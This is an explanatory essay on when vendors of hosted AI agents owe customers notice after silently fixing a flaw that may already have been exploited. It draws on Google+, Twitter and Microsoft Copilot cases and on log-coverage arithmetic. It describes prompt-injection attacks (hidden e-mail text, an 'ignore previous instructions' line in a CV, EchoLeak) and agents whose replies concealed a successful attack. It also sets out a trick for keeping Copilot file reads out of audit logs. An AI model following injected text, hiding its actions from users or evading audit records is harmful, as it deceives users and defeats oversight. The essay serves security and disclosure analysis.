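# When a vendor must tell customers that a fixed AI agent flaw may already have been exploited

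## Hosted agents, silent fixes and what a vendor can know about past attacks

AI agents are programs in which a language model reads material, chooses steps and carries them out with tools such as an email account, a database or a web browser. Many companies rent them from a vendor that runs the software on its own systems. When such an agent has a security flaw, the vendor can usually fix it for every customer at once, often without anyone noticing. The fix stops future attacks, but someone may already have used the flaw. What warning the vendor owes customers about that earlier period depends partly on law and partly on custom.

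In a hypothetical case, a vendor runs an agent that sorts incoming mail for 1,000 companies. Early in June, a researcher shows the vendor that a stranger can make the agent forward a company's invoices to any address by sending the company an e-mail with hidden text. The vendor blocks such forwarding the same evening. But the flaw has existed since 1 January, and the vendor has logs for only the last thirty days, which show no sign of an attack. What should the vendor tell the companies about January to April, for which it has no logs?

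The exposure window is the time from when someone could first exploit the flaw until the vendor had completely fixed it. Here it runs from 1 January to the evening of the repair.

### What the vendor runs, and how an attacker gets in

A hosted service, such as a cloud service or "software as a service" (SaaS), is software that the vendor runs on its own systems and customers use over a network. A managed agent platform is a hosted service on which customers build or use AI agents, and the vendor controls the runtime, the software that executes the agent's steps. On one such platform, Claude Managed Agents, the customer picks the model, the instructions and the tools, while Anthropic supplies the loop that calls the model, runs the tools and stores the results, according to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* explains that managed platforms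 appeal to teams because scaling and securing agents themselves became harder as the agents ran longer, executed more code and touched more systems.

Some flaws in these services are of a kind security teams have known for decades. CyberScoop reported on one in the AI agent components of ServiceNow, a platform companies use for IT support and other internal processes. It allowed a stranger without a login to impersonate a legitimate user and act in that user's name. Prompt injection is newer. An attacker places text in material that an AI system will read, so that the system treats the text as an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions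 and approve the application, and the system does so. The attacker does not need an account. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), it is enough to be able to place content in a web page, e-mail, document or database record that the agent reads.

A language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully cure prompt injection, and recommends hard limits on what a misled system can do. This means a "fixed" agent can still be vulnerable. In the invented case, the vendor has blocked the forwarding of invoices, but hidden text can still mislead the model.

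Attack success rates vary considerably between tests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, between 15% and 20% of test runs ended in compromise, depending on how the results were judged, though its models include older and smaller ones. Neither figure measures the chance that someone attacked a particular customer. The competitors could read the whole conversation in advance and knew which tool call they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind.

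The competition's second condition is more relevant to the question of notice. In nearly all the scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final reply gave no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asked for urgent e-mails, and the agent marked a message about a contract deadline as read, left it out, and returned an otherwise normal summary. A vendor therefore cannot assume that customers would have complained if an attack had succeeded.

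### Who holds which records

Evidence of an attack on a hosted agent lies in up to three places, and no one party can normally see all of them.

The vendor has the runtime logs, which record requests that reached the service, tool calls and traffic between internal components. Some platforms share part of this record with customers. On Claude Managed Agents, for example, Anthropic stores the history of each session, including user messages and tool results, until the customer deletes it, and the customer can retrieve all of it. But customers of a hosted service do not normally see the layer beneath the sessions, where a request from a stranger would appear.

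The customer has an audit log, which records who or what opened or changed its data. According to Microsoft's documentation for Copilot, its family of AI assistants, each log entry names the user, the time and the application, and lists the files, e-mails and sites that Copilot opened to produce its answer. A field marks whether the system detected a prompt injection in one of them, but this is little help in finding attacks that the system missed. The entry contains identifiers for the prompt and the reply, but not their text. Separate retention policies cover the text, and customers can set these to delete it. Audit entries last 180 days by default, according to Microsoft's training material. On Copilot Studio, where customers build their own agents, they need a Microsoft 365 licence for each user to record audit events and save transcripts. Because of these differences in settings and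 licences, two customers of the same platform can have quite different evidence of the same attack.

The customer's own mail and documents may also hold evidence. If the attack came by e-mail, the message may still be in the mailbox with its hidden text intact. The vendor often has no legitimate reason to read it. The customer is free to read it, but doesn't know what to look for in five months of mail unless the vendor supplies an indicator. An indicator is a concrete trace that a customer can search for, such as an address, a time or a text pattern. Reading through the agent's tool history is a poor substitute, since Dziemian and colleagues judge these logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

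### Why vendors came to fix flaws silently

A vendor in this position could separately announce the flaw, the fix and possible exploitation. Possible exploitation means that the available records neither show that someone exploited the flaw nor rule it out. A vendor can be frank about the flaw and the fix without mentioning possible exploitation.

The vendor can also choose whether to keep silent, issue a public advisory that describes the flaw to nobody in particular, or send a direct notice to each customer that the flaw may have affected. A fix that the vendor announces neither to customers nor to the public is a silent fix. Amazon Web Services (AWS) seems to have made one in March 2026 in Amazon Quick, a workplace assistant with AI chat agents. Administrators could bar users from the agents, but the bar worked only in the visible interface, and a blocked user could still reach the agents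 by sending a request directly to the server. VPN Central's *Amazon Quick Bug Let Restricted Users Access AI Chat Agents* reports that, according to Fog Security, the firm that found the flaw, AWS repaired it, told no customers and published no advisory.

Vendors had a sensible reason for fixing hosted software silently. When customers install software themselves, the vendor has to announce a security fix, because the fix protects nobody until customers apply it. Microsoft (2022) explained that a fix to its cloud reaches every user at once and usually requires no action from them. It said it would list such a flaw in the public catalogue of CVE records only when it had some action to recommend, though it also promised to notify customers when it detected an effect on them. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) says that cloud providers across the industry likewise kept flaws to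 themselves unless customers had to act, on the understanding that people with nothing to install needed no further information. In the same post, Microsoft announced that it would start publishing CVE records for critical cloud flaws whether or not customers had to act.

Data Center Knowledge reported in *Microsoft: We Don't Want to Zero-Day Our Customers* that Amit Yoran, then chief executive of the security company Tenable, had accused Microsoft of "silently" patching a flaw in its Azure Synapse service and playing down the risk.

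A better argument for keeping quiet, at least for a while, applies when the same software also runs on customers' own machines. In April 2026 the firm Searchlight Cyber reported a serious flaw to ServiceNow, which patched its hosted copies almost immediately but needed until 13 July to ship a fix for everyone else. Attacks followed within five days of publication. Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs told SC Media that the three quiet months were "a feature, not a failure". That seems right, because a notice to hosted customers in April would probably have leaked and exposed customers with unpatched copies to attack. But the argument no longer applies once every copy has a fix, and it barely applies to an agent that runs only on the vendor's servers.

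Customers with no patch to install still need to hear about a fixed flaw, because they may have other work to do. Writing about a different ServiceNow flaw, TechInformed described two tasks for customers, which were to confirm the update and then to search past access logs for odd requests, ideally over at least the last 90 days. The vendor's fix completes only the first task, and it does not recover data that an attacker has already taken. If the agent held passwords or access tokens for other systems, a stolen token may keep working until someone replaces it, and often only the customer can. The customer may also have legal duties to the people whose data the agent handled, which it cannot meet if it doesn't know about the incident.

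### Four states of knowledge

After fixing a flaw, a vendor may have found evidence that the flaw was exploited. It may have searched good records and found none, or searched poor records and found none. Or nobody may have looked.

According to The Hacker News (2026), ServiceNow found in June 2026 that someone had exploited a flaw in its hosted systems to query the tables of a subset of customers from 2 June onwards. It changed those systems on 5 June to block users without a login. It had received a confidential report of a similar problem on 22 April, 44 days before the fix. ServiceNow contacted the affected customers directly. CX Today's *ServiceNow Patches Data Exposure Vulnerability* quotes its message to the rest, which said that customers who had not heard from the company could assume it had observed no such activity, and that they need do nothing for now. Logs confirmed the access,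 but ServiceNow was still investigating who was responsible. It believed that the queries came from security researchers or from customers doing their own tests.

When a vendor has good records and finds no sign of past attacks in them, the model for its disclosure is the bulletin that AWS (2022) published about AppSync, a service for connecting applications to data. A researcher had found a way to make AppSync act across the accounts of different customers. AWS searched its logs back to the launch of the service and found that the only accounts involved were the researcher's own test accounts. Readers have to take the company's word for this, but they know the search covered the whole period in which the flaw could have been exploited.

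The vendor in the invented case found no sign of exploitation, but its logs cover only thirty days of the five months in which the flaw could have been exploited. Even complete logs may not reveal an attack if the flaw lets a stranger impersonate a real user, because the attacker's activity may look like that user's ordinary work.

Vendors do not advertise that they never checked for past attacks, so after a silent fix like the one in Amazon Quick, customers cannot tell whether the vendor searched its logs and found no sign of exploitation, or never searched them.

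A vendor can truthfully say "we have no evidence of exploitation" in every one of these situations except the one where it found some. ServiceNow said essentially this about the impersonation flaw in its AI agents, and customers can't tell from the statement alone which situation applies. The statement can also become outdated. In the July case, ServiceNow said in its advisory that it knew of no active exploitation, and SecurityWeek found that line still in place after an outside firm had reported attacks.

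Companies have long used the phrase in letters to consumers. In *You 'Might' Be Affected*, Zou, Danino and colleagues (2019) read 161 American breach notices from the first half of 2018. In 14% of them the company said it had no evidence that the data had been compromised, and in 40% that it had no evidence of misuse. Zou and colleagues accept that such statements may be accurate, but warn that readers take them as evidence that there is no risk. Notices have since become less likely to give the cause of the breach. In the 2018 sample 93% did, but in 2025 only about three in ten did, according to Identity Theft Resource Center figures reported in IT Brew (2026).

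### What a clean search is worth

Two searches that both find no attack can differ greatly in how strongly they suggest that none took place. To calculate the difference, let p be the probability, before anyone looks, that an attacker used the flaw against a given customer. Let c be the log coverage, the probability that the available records would reveal an attack if one had taken place. Assume that a search never raises a false alarm.

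A search comes back clean in two ways. Either an attack happened and the records missed it, which has probability p(1 − c), or no attack happened, which has probability 1 − p. Together these make 1 − pc. So the probability of an attack, given a clean search, is

p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

If p is 5%, attackers hit 50 of the 1,000 companies on average. With 90% coverage, the search finds 45 of the 50. Of the 955 companies with clean results, 5 are victims, or about 0.5%. With 10% coverage, the search finds 5 victims. Of the 995 companies with clean results, 45 are victims, or about 4.5%. In both cases, the vendor could truthfully tell every company with a clean result that it found no evidence of an attack. With 10% coverage, the companies would learn almost nothing from this, because the figure would be 5% with no search at all.

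The numbers are illustrative. Nobody knows p for a real flaw, but a vendor can sometimes tell that it is relatively high. When several people independently report the same flaw within weeks, as happened to ServiceNow between April and June, others may have found it without reporting it. Coverage is easier to estimate because it depends partly on dates. If an attack on the mail agent was equally likely on any day since 1 January, thirty days of logs cannot give coverage above about a fifth, however good they are. At p = 5%, a clean search then still leaves about a 4% chance that the flaw was exploited.

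A vendor cannot recover logs it did not keep. Rapid7 (2015) noted that the companies able to make strong statements after a breach are those that assumed one would come and paid to store the evidence for months or years. But the vendor's logs are only one of the three sets of records. If the vendor tells the 1,000 companies what the hidden text looked like, those that kept their mail can search it back to 1 January, and coverage rises well above a fifth.

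## Google+ and Twitter: bugs fixed without notice and revealed later

Google in 2018 and Twitter in 2022 each fixed a flaw in its social network without telling users, and had to explain months later why it had not told them. Neither service was an AI agent, but each company ran the software itself and could not tell exactly whose data the flaw had exposed.

### Google+ and its two weeks of logs

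Google launched Google+ in 2011 as a rival to Facebook. Outside developers could write apps that fetched Google+ data through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data from another. A user could let an app see their own profile and the public part of their friends' profiles. Because of a bug, the app could also see details that friends had shared with that user but not with the public. *Project Strobe* (Smith, 2018), Google's public account of the matter, said these details included names, email addresses, occupations, genders and ages, but not posts, messages or phone numbers.

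The exposure lasted from 2015 until March 2018, when Google found the bug while reviewing outside developers' access and fixed it immediately. Smith reported that up to 500,000 accounts were potentially affected, and Fortune (2018) gave the more exact figure of 496,951 users. Up to 438 apps may have used the API. Google kept this API's logs for only two weeks, so it could examine only the two weeks before the fix. EFF, a digital rights group, pointed out that nobody could tell from those logs how many people the bug had affected over three years.

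Smith wrote that Google kept the logs for only two weeks to protect privacy, which is a respectable reason because a record of which app opened whose profile is itself sensitive. But this left Google with almost no record of earlier activity. If misuse was equally likely on any day of the three years, two weeks of logs give a log coverage of about 1.3%, and a 5% suspicion of misuse would fall only to 4.9% after a search that found nothing. Coverage was better for an app that collected profiles continuously, because its requests would also appear in the final two weeks. Even then, the logs would show what the app fetched but not what its developer did with the data, which limits how much reassurance Smith's statement that Google had found no evidence of misuse can offer.

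To decide whether to tell users, Google's privacy office considered what type of data the bug had exposed, whether Google could identify the users to inform, whether there was any evidence of misuse, and whether developers or users could take any useful step. Smith reported that the bug met none of these four tests. Having only two weeks of logs made two of them harder to meet, because Google could not identify the affected users and had little chance of finding misuse.

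Google's staff were also concerned about publicity. In March 2018 the press reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political research firm, had harvested data from Facebook profiles, and Congress soon held hearings. Around this time, Google's legal and policy staff wrote a memo for senior executives. According to allegations by Google's shareholders, which Judge Sandra Ikuta (2021) set out in *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation*, the staff warned that disclosure would probably trigger "immediate regulatory interest" and that it "almost guarantees" that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, would have to testify before Congress.

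The memo's influence on the decision is disputed. A person familiar with Google's thinking told the Wall Street Journal that the memo "wasn't a factor" and reflected internal disagreement about how to handle the matter, Gizmodo reported. IAPP's *Google to clamp down on third-party access after discovering privacy glitch* reports that Google's lawyers had also advised that the law did not require the company to tell the public.

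The Journal revealed the bug and the memo on 8 October 2018. Google published Smith's post the same day and announced that it would close Google+ to consumers. Lee reported for the BBC, in *Google+ shutting down after users' data is exposed*, that Google maintained the issue had not been serious enough to inform the public. Democratic senators asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate and wrote that because of Google's limited logs "we may never know the full extent of the damage".

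A Google+ software update in November 2018 again let apps see profile details that users had not made public. The bug affected about 52.5 million users, but Google found it in routine testing, and apps had the access for only six days. This time, Google announced the bug itself, in December, and began notifying the affected consumers and business customers. It sent the businesses' administrators a list of their affected users and moved the closure of consumer Google+ forward from August to April 2019.

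On three of Google's four tests, the case for notice was hardly stronger than before. The data were of the same kind, Google again had no evidence of misuse, and it named no step that users should take. But it could now identify the affected users. If it still kept two weeks of logs, they covered all six days. Google had also just faced two months of criticism for keeping quiet, which may have mattered as much as the logs.

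### What the Ninth Circuit decided

Shareholders of Alphabet, Google's parent company, sued three days after the Journal's article. The State of Rhode Island led the case on behalf of its public employees' pension fund. The suit concerned what Alphabet had told investors, not whether users had a right to be warned.

Alphabet had filed quarterly reports with the US securities regulator in April and July 2018, after the fix and, according to the complaint, after executives had read the memo. In both reports, it said there had been "no material changes" to the risks described in its last annual report. Those risks included harm to its reputation and business from concerns about privacy and security. Neither quarterly report mentioned the bug.

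A district judge dismissed the suit in 2020. In June 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, revived part of it in a unanimous opinion by Judge Ikuta. At this stage, a court takes the facts in the complaint as true and asks only whether they would amount to a violation. The judges therefore ruled that the shareholders had alleged enough to continue, without deciding whether Alphabet had deceived anyone.

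Securities law forbids a company to leave out an important fact when the omission makes something it did say misleading, but does not require it to publish everything investors would like to know. The panel held that the two quarterly reports could fall under this rule, because a warning that a risk "could" or "may" arise can mislead investors when the company knows the risk has already materialised.

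Alphabet replied that the reports were accurate because Google had fixed the bug before filing them. Ikuta rejected this argument for several reasons. Google's business depends on trust, so "merely plugging the hole" did not remove the consequences of three years of exposure. Google's inability to determine the scope of the damage also pointed to serious weaknesses in its security controls. And the memo covered vulnerabilities other than the one Google had fixed. Under its own tests, Google had counted its inability to identify users as a reason not to notify them. The court treated that same inability as something investors might have wanted to know about.

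Alphabet also argued that nobody had suffered harm and that the bug had released no financial or medical data. The panel answered that a security incident can matter to investors without either. It relied partly on the fall in Alphabet's share price and the political reaction after the article.

Ten other statements did not support a claim. Most were general assurances that the panel considered too vague to mislead, such as one that Google had a "very robust and strong privacy program". On Alphabet's earnings calls, the head of investor relations referred listeners to the same list of risks, and the panel held that this was not misleading because the referral did not add that nothing had changed. The panel also revived a separate claim that the defendants had taken part in a wider scheme to deceive investors, but only because Alphabet had never asked the lower court to dismiss that claim.

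The decision established no duty to notify users, or even a general duty to tell investors about a fixed flaw. A company may still keep quiet if it says nothing misleading. The decision also gives little help to customers of a vendor without publicly traded shares, which usually files no quarterly reports. And a flaw in one minor product of a very large company might not be material to its investors.

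Alphabet still agreed to pay $350 million to settle the case in February 2024, after trying and failing to take it to the US Supreme Court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Investors Land $350 Million to Settle Data-Privacy Suit* (2024). The US District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement that September in its *Order Granting Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2024). Alphabet admitted no liability, and no court decided whether it had misled its shareholders.

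The D&amp;O Diary (2024), a blog on directors' liability, said the Google+ settlement was apparently the largest ever in a shareholder suit over privacy or cybersecurity. The previous record for a cybersecurity case was $149 million, which the credit bureau Equifax paid after a data breach. The Google+ settlement was more than twice as large, although nobody had shown that anyone misused the data.

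The $350 million went to people who had bought Alphabet shares between April 2018 and April 2019. Google+ users had settled separately for $7.5 million in 2020, according to Reuters' *Google to pay $350 million to settle shareholders' data privacy lawsuit* (2024). Shareholders received almost 47 times as much as the users whose profiles had been exposed. A vendor's lawyers could reasonably conclude from these figures that they should put the wording of the next quarterly report ahead of notifying users.

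### Twitter and the data that turned up for sale

In June 2021 Twitter introduced a flaw into its login process when it changed its code. Anyone who entered an email address or phone number could learn which Twitter account, if any, it belonged to. The flaw exposed no passwords, but an attacker with a long list of phone numbers could submit them all and build a directory linking numbers to accounts, including accounts whose owners used false names.

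A security researcher reported the flaw in January 2022 through Twitter's bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. Twitter investigated and fixed it, about seven months after introducing it. In a later notice, Twitter (2022) said that at the time it had "no evidence to suggest someone had taken advantage of the vulnerability". Twitter did not explain which records it had searched or how far back they went.

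In July a seller with the username "devil" offered the data on a hacking forum for at least $30,000 (Fortune, 2022). CyberInsider, which broke the story, put the number of accounts at 5.4 million. Its reporters spoke to the seller and checked a sample of the data. Twitter then reviewed a sample too, and on 5 August confirmed that someone had exploited the flaw before the fix. The collection later grew to 6.7 million unique email addresses, including a separate list of 1.4 million from suspended accounts, according to the *Twitter Data Breach* entry on Have I Been Pwned, which lets people check whether their details have leaked.

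Twitter now sent a direct notice to the account owners it could confirm were affected. It also published a notice because it could not confirm every affected account, and it expressed particular concern for people with pseudonymous accounts whom "state or other actors" might target. Google had also had difficulty identifying affected users, but had treated that as a reason not to give notice.

More data appeared online in November. Twitter (2022) compared it with the July data and reported in December that the two sets were the same. On 23 December the Data Protection Commission (2022), the Irish regulator that supervises many American technology companies in Europe, opened an inquiry into the datasets. It considered that Twitter "may have" infringed European data protection law. Days later it told the BBC that it would also look into other Twitter data offered for sale, according to SiliconANGLE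 (2022). Opening an inquiry does not establish an infringement, and none of the four final decisions from 2025 in the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) concerned Twitter.

The regulator had already ruled against Twitter over an earlier bug. That bug affected protected accounts on Android phones, and Twitter had also learned of it through the bug bounty, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry Concerning Twitter International Company (‘TIC’)*. The case ended in December 2020 with a fine of €450,000, according to Scottish Legal News' *Ireland*. The fine was for notifying the regulator too late and documenting the breach poorly, so the case did not settle when a company must warn users about a flaw that someone may have exploited.

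### Whether a warning would have helped

Both companies looked for misuse and reported no evidence of it. The attack on Twitter had already happened by then. Nobody has shown that anyone exploited the Google+ bug, and perhaps no developer noticed it.

No Google+ data surfaced later, but that is only weak evidence that none was misused. Twitter learned of the attack because a criminal publicly tried to sell a large, recognisable collection of data. A developer who quietly used Google+ profiles to target advertising would have had no reason to offer them for sale. A vendor cannot count on outsiders to reveal an attack, as they did with Twitter.

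Google's decision can still be defended. The shareholders' complaint put Google+ at 395 million monthly users, so if Google had warned every user in the spring of 2018, only about one recipient in 800 would have held one of the half a million accounts it had counted. Recipients could not have found out whether they were affected. They had no password to change or software to update, and they could not take back an email address or date of birth that an app had already copied. The warning would mainly have worried people, and people who get many such warnings may stop reading them. This is a practical concern for Google, which sends millions of privacy and security notifications every year, according to Smith.

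Twitter's notice partly supports the same defence. The company told readers that there was "no action for you to take specific to this issue" and gave general advice, such as turning on two-factor authentication and keeping a publicly known phone number off a pseudonymous account. Publishing this in January would not have recovered the data, because the attacker had collected it before the fix.

But the defence assumes that the vendor knows what its users could do. EFF gave the example of survivors of domestic violence, who may share where they live with trusted friends but not with the public. A dissident with a pseudonymous Twitter account is in a similar position. Either might move, close an account or take more care with strangers after learning that someone may have their details. Twitter's users lost about seven months in which they could have taken such precautions, and although this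 would have made no difference to most of them, it could have been important for a few.

The worry about alarming people is also a stronger argument against writing to everyone individually than against a public advisory, which people at particular risk can find and others can ignore. Google could have published most of its October 2018 disclosure in the spring, including that it could not tell whom the bug had affected.

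This defence is even weaker for a vendor of hosted agents. In the hypothetical mail agent case, the vendor knows all 1,000 companies by name and can write to each of them without alarming millions of people who weren't affected. The companies can also act on a notice by searching their mail and checking where their invoices went.

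## Microsoft 365 Copilot: missing audit records fixed without telling customers

A customer who receives a warning can check its records only if those records are accurate. In the summer of 2025, Microsoft fixed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and its other office programs. The flaw left files out of customers' audit logs, and Microsoft did not tell customers that their older entries might be incomplete.

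### How the flaw came to light

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, noticed that Copilot's audit log was unreliable. He was using Copilot to generate audit entries for a feature Pistachio was developing that relied on them. He described what followed in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. Normally, when a user asked Copilot to summarise a file, the log showed that Copilot had opened the file on the user's behalf. If the user asked for a summary that did not link to the file, Copilot still produced one, but the log no longer showed which file Copilot had read.

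This worked on any file the user had permission to open and took no technical skill. Korman had found the problem by accident, so he concluded that ordinary users must have been triggering it by accident too.

Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft immediately. On 7 July Microsoft changed the report's status to "reproducing", the stage at which it checks that a flaw is real. When Korman went back on 10 July to add evidence, Copilot already behaved differently. He asked why, and Microsoft moved the report to its next stage without explaining. On 2 August it told him that a full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish from 18 August. It later said it would not assign a CVE number, and on a call on 14 August it said it had no plans to disclose the flaw.

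This account of the exchange comes from Korman. heise online's article *AI assistant* retold it without a reply from Microsoft, so Microsoft's reasons are known only from the messages Korman quoted.

The flaw was also older than his report. Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security firm Zenity, had disclosed it at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, according to Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaw Allowing Audit Log Evasion*, so customers were exposed for at least a year. This makes it harder to defend the silent fix on the grounds that publicity would have taught people the trick, because anyone who heard Bargury's talk could already have been using it.

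### Microsoft's reasons for issuing no CVE

Microsoft first told Korman that it gave CVE numbers to fixes when "customers need to take action to stay protected". Copilot would receive this fix automatically, so customers had nothing to install. Korman pointed out that this contradicted Microsoft's policy, since the company had promised in 2024 to publish CVE records for critical cloud flaws whether or not customers had to act. Microsoft then said instead that the promise covered only critical flaws, and that it had rated this one "important", one level below "critical". Korman had not known until then that Microsoft had rated the flaw.

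The second reason does fit the policy, as Korman conceded. Microsoft also seems to apply the threshold consistently. It rated SearchLeak, a 2026 flaw in the same product, as critical and issued a CVE record for it, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

Korman objected to the rule itself. He argued that a flaw should get a CVE record if anyone other than Microsoft has to assess the risk, and that this depends on what the flaw does, regardless of its severity label. Customers did have to assess the risk from this flaw. Companies use audit logs to investigate leaks and as evidence in lawsuits, and some rely on them to meet legal duties, such as those under HIPAA, the US health data law. Each company had to decide which of the conclusions it had drawn from its logs still held. Microsoft could not decide this for them because it did not know what they had used the logs for.

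Microsoft's rating is still understandable. The flaw gave nobody access to files they could not already open, and an outsider would first have needed a working account. A severity scale that mainly measures what an attacker can read or change will give a missing log entry a modest score.

But a severity threshold for CVE records does not explain why Microsoft didn't tell customers some other way. It already had a channel for notifying administrators and has used it for smaller faults in the same log. Microsoft's *AccessedResources field populated in Purview for Meeting Copilot Interactions*, a notice about a March 2024 update, said that the list of opened files had been empty in entries for Copilot in meetings and would now contain a link to the recording. In December 2025, four months after the silent fix, Microsoft (2025) notified customers that an audit entry had shown a Microsoft email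 address instead of "Microsoft Corporation". The notice said that customers did not need to do anything, but Microsoft sent it anyway. Employees could not have used either fault to hide something, which may have made these faults easier to announce.

### What was missing, and whether Microsoft restored it

Published accounts disagree about how much was missing from the audit log. Korman wrote that the log was "empty", and Petri reported that Copilot created no entry. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records*, Copilot did create an entry, but it lacked the name of the file. The incomplete field was probably AccessedResources, which lists what Copilot opened. Microsoft could have settled the question in one sentence, and the answer matters to investigators because even an entry without the file name shows that a certain user asked Copilot something at a certain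 time.

Office 365 for IT Pros also tested the fix by asking Copilot to find a recent document and summarise it without a link or reference. The new audit entry listed the files that Copilot had read. Microsoft 365 also keeps copies of Copilot conversations in the user's mailbox for compliance, and the test found that these now listed the files too, apparently because Microsoft had changed what the copies store.

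The test covered only new entries. Microsoft might have been able to fill in the old ones if its own runtime logs showed which files Copilot had opened, but neither Korman nor Office 365 for IT Pros reported that Microsoft had done so. In December 2025, Microsoft announced that it would correct the wrong name, but it promised accurate entries only in future logs.

Most of the old entries have since disappeared. Customers can usually keep audit data for 180 days, or up to 365 with Microsoft's more expensive E5 licence, according to Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview*. Under the 180-day limit, logs went back only to February 2025 when the fix arrived, so customers had already lost the first six months after Bargury's talk. The last entries from before the fix expired in February 2026, or in August 2026 for E5 customers. A notice in August 2025 would have given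 customers time to export their remaining entries and preserve the mailbox copies, but a notice now would come too late for most of them to check anything.

### An employee leaves with confidential files

An invented case shows how the flaw could mislead an investigation. In June 2025, an engineer who is about to leave a manufacturer for a competitor asks Copilot to summarise twelve confidential documents and copies the summaries into private notes. For nine of them, including next year's price list, the engineer asks for a summary without a link to the document. The engineer has permission to open all twelve, so nothing looks unusual at the time.

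In September the competitor starts to undercut the company's bids, and the company asks an investigator to find out who had seen the price list. Microsoft lets investigators search Copilot entries by user or by file, folder or site. The investigator searches for the price list and finds no entry connecting it to the engineer. The ordinary record of opened files does not help either, because when Copilot reads a file for a user, the log records a Copilot interaction and not a normal file access, as Pistachio explains. But the search does find a colleague who opened the price list in June for a good reason, whom the investigator begins to suspect.

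A more careful investigator would also search for everything the engineer did. If Office 365 for IT Pros described the gap correctly, the search would return nine Copilot entries with empty file lists. These would not necessarily look suspicious, because a sample entry in Microsoft's documentation has an empty file list too. That entry comes from a request made inside Word, and the open document appears in a different field. Even an investigator who recognised the gap could not treat it as proof of intent, since users also caused it by accident.

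The arithmetic used for the mail agent shows the size of the error. Suppose the investigator starts by thinking there is a 20% chance that the engineer read the price list through Copilot, and believes that the log records 95% of such readings. If a search of the log finds nothing, the estimate drops to about 1.2%. In fact the log recorded only three of the engineer's twelve readings, or 25%, so the estimate should have dropped only to about 16%. The investigator would probably close the case at 1.2%, but might interview the engineer at 16%.

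In the Google+ case, Google knew that it had only two weeks of logs and could allow for that. Copilot customers had no reason to think that their log coverage was low, so they would have put far too much trust in a search that found nothing. Coverage was also lowest for the people an investigator most wants to catch, because someone who knew the trick could stay out of the log every time, while a user with nothing to hide would usually accept the link and be logged.

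The flaw could also spoil the investigation of any theft that involved Copilot, including thefts that had nothing to do with the flaw. If a criminal stole an employee's password in the spring of 2025 and used Copilot to read files, the company would normally check the audit log to find out which files the criminal had seen and whom it had to inform. The flaw meant that those entries could be missing. Customers were also unlikely to discover the flaw themselves, because missing entries are hard to notice.

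### A second gap, in Copilot Studio

Within two weeks of the fix, researchers found another gap in Microsoft's logs, this time in Copilot Studio, its service for building agents. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026), the service failed to log four kinds of administrative change that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged. The gap lasted for about four weeks from 29 August 2025, and had probably existed for some time before. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have opened it to anonymous users and switched off the logging of its conversations, and the audit log would have shown neither change.

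Microsoft again rated the problem "important" and fixed the logging by early October. In November Datadog found that two of the four kinds of change were again missing from the log, and in later tests they appeared only sometimes or not at all. Microsoft said in March 2026 that it could not reproduce this. In *Copilot Studio Auditing*, a post on Microsoft's user forum, sachinajjaplar (2026) reported a related fault in which the log recorded a change to an agent's icon after a change to its authentication settings.

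Datadog's post is a good model for the notice Microsoft could have sent about the first gap. It gives the dates, names each type of missing entry, and lists substitute searches, such as sign-ins to Copilot Studio and records of users creating or deleting agents. These searches cannot recover the lost entries, but they can show who was working with agents at the time. For the first gap, Microsoft could similarly have pointed customers to the mailbox copies. Such details are of little use to an attacker once the fix is in place.

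### EchoLeak, a flaw that did get a CVE record

Microsoft was more open about EchoLeak, a flaw that let an outsider steal data from Copilot by prompt injection. An attacker could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could read the email, follow the instructions and send confidential material to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything.

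Aim Security identified the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft tried to fix it in April but found further problems in May, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that the five months Microsoft needed were "on the (very) high side". *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the completed fix to May. Both companies disclosed the flaw on 11 June, when Microsoft published the record CVE-2025-32711.

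Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 (critical). The copy of the record in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, also shows a score of 7.5 (high) from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, whose scorers assumed that the damage stayed within Copilot and that the attacker could not alter any data. The lower score made no difference because Microsoft uses its own severity ratings to decide whether to publish. But if specialists can disagree this much about one flaw, severity is an unreliable basis for deciding whether to tell customers about it.

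Microsoft told Goldman that it had fixed the flaw "before our customers were impacted" and that customers did not need to do anything. It published the record only for transparency, according to heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*. *EchoLeak*, a Q&A page from Aim Labs, repeated Microsoft's assurance that the flaw had affected no customers, and added that readers' organisations had very likely been at risk until recently under Copilot's default settings.

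The assurance went further than the usual "no evidence of exploitation", but customers had little way to check it. Unlike AWS's bulletin on AppSync, Microsoft's statement to Goldman does not say which logs the company searched or how far back they went. The CVE record identifies the product and the general type of flaw, and notes that the flaw was in a hosted service. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, added an assessment to the record and entered "none" under exploitation. The record does not say when the flaw first became exploitable or when Microsoft fixed it, and it gives customers no indicator to search for.

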